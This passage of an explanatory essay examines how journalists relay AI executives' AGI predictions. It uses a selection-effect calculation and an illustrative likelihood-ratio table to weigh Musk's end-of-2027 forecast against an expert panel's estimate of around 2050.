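Journalists' working habits explain some of this. One told the Reuters Institute that reporters tend to stick with someone who has "a plausible manner and speaks well". Others admitted to reusing quotations from other outlets, so a reader may see one remark in several newspapers and mistake it for several pieces of evidence. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Time, 2025), by a Norwegian journalist, describes research on how reporters quote a source instead of checking a claim, because the source then carries the burden of proof. A newspaper can accurately report that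 Musk expects AGI next year without anyone on its staff asking whether he is likely to be right.

Journalists can rely on sources in this way without being enthusiastic about AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek and colleagues, 2026) examined 208 articles from three leading American newspapers, published in the year before generative AI became popular. The coverage was mostly cautious, but it was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers.

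Selecting speakers by fame can make even a good forecaster's statement uninformative. Suppose that 20 famous executives each announce a capability 60% of the time if it is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't, and that they decide independently. Newspapers report anyone who announces it. Even if it isn't coming, the chance that at least one of the 20 will announce it is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 98.8%.

A reader who sees only the headline "Technology leader predicts breakthrough" should therefore raise their estimate that the capability is coming from 20% to 20.2%. Knowing how many executives kept quiet would help much more, because on average eight would keep quiet if the capability were coming and 16 if it weren't. But newspapers seldom report that an executive made no prediction.

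### Musk's 2027 against the panel's 2050

On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. That spring, the median expert on the LEAP panel had said that if AGI arrives this century, it will probably arrive around 2050. A reader can weigh Musk's claim by choosing one event and one deadline, then estimating how much his statement should change the probability that the event happens by then. This is better than averaging the two dates to get 2038 or 2039, because neither Musk nor the panel gave any reason to favour those years.

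The panel's and Musk's definitions are fairly close. The panel's requires AI to outperform very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a limited cost. Musk's is stricter because it uses the words "anything" and "superhuman", but looser because it sets no cost limit and leaves out face-to-face work. The panel's definition is better to use because it has written rules, and it can be combined with Musk's deadline of the end of 2027.

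The panel's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If that chance is spread evenly over the intervening years, the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is a little over 2%. But the experts answered before AI had solved any of the Millennium problems, so a listener might raise the figure to 4%. This adjustment is a guess, but it is based on public evidence rather than anything Musk said.

The next step is to estimate the likelihood ratio of Musk's statement. The table starts with an honest executive who sees the world's best models, then changes one assumption at a time until the description fits Musk. Every percentage is illustrative.

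| Speaker | Says so if it is true | Says so if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest head of a leading AI company | 50% | 10% | 5 | 17% |
| The same person with weaker access | 50% | 25% | 2 | 7.7% |
| With a financial interest as well | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 5.5% |
| With Musk's past statements as well | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 4.4% |

Musk's company was still behind Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026, and he has a financial reason to announce rapid progress whether or not he has seen it. His past statements matter most, because he has predicted at least once a year since 2024 that AGI was less than two years away. He would very probably have said something similar in 2026 whatever the evidence showed.

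It would be a mistake to give this prediction a 16% chance because 16% of Musk's dated predictions came true on time. That would raise the estimate from 4% to 16%, treating a poor record as strong evidence in his favour. Most of those predictions were about cars and rockets, and a prediction of superhuman AI within 16 months may be much less likely to come true than a typical one of them.

If Altman made the same prediction today, it would justify a larger adjustment, because his company's models are among the best and he has named fewer dates. With a ratio of 2, the estimate would rise from 4% to nearly 8%. But his January 2025 forecast that AGI would probably arrive by January 2029 adds little to the panel's view, because by the spring of 2026 the experts could see most of what he had known when he made it.

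The definition of AGI affects the estimate more than either man's statement does. If AGI only had to match people at most kinds of intellectual work, a listener might reasonably start at 20% instead of 4%, and Musk's forecast would then raise the estimate to about 22%. Working out what a leader means by AGI is therefore a better use of a listener's time than judging how confident he sounds.
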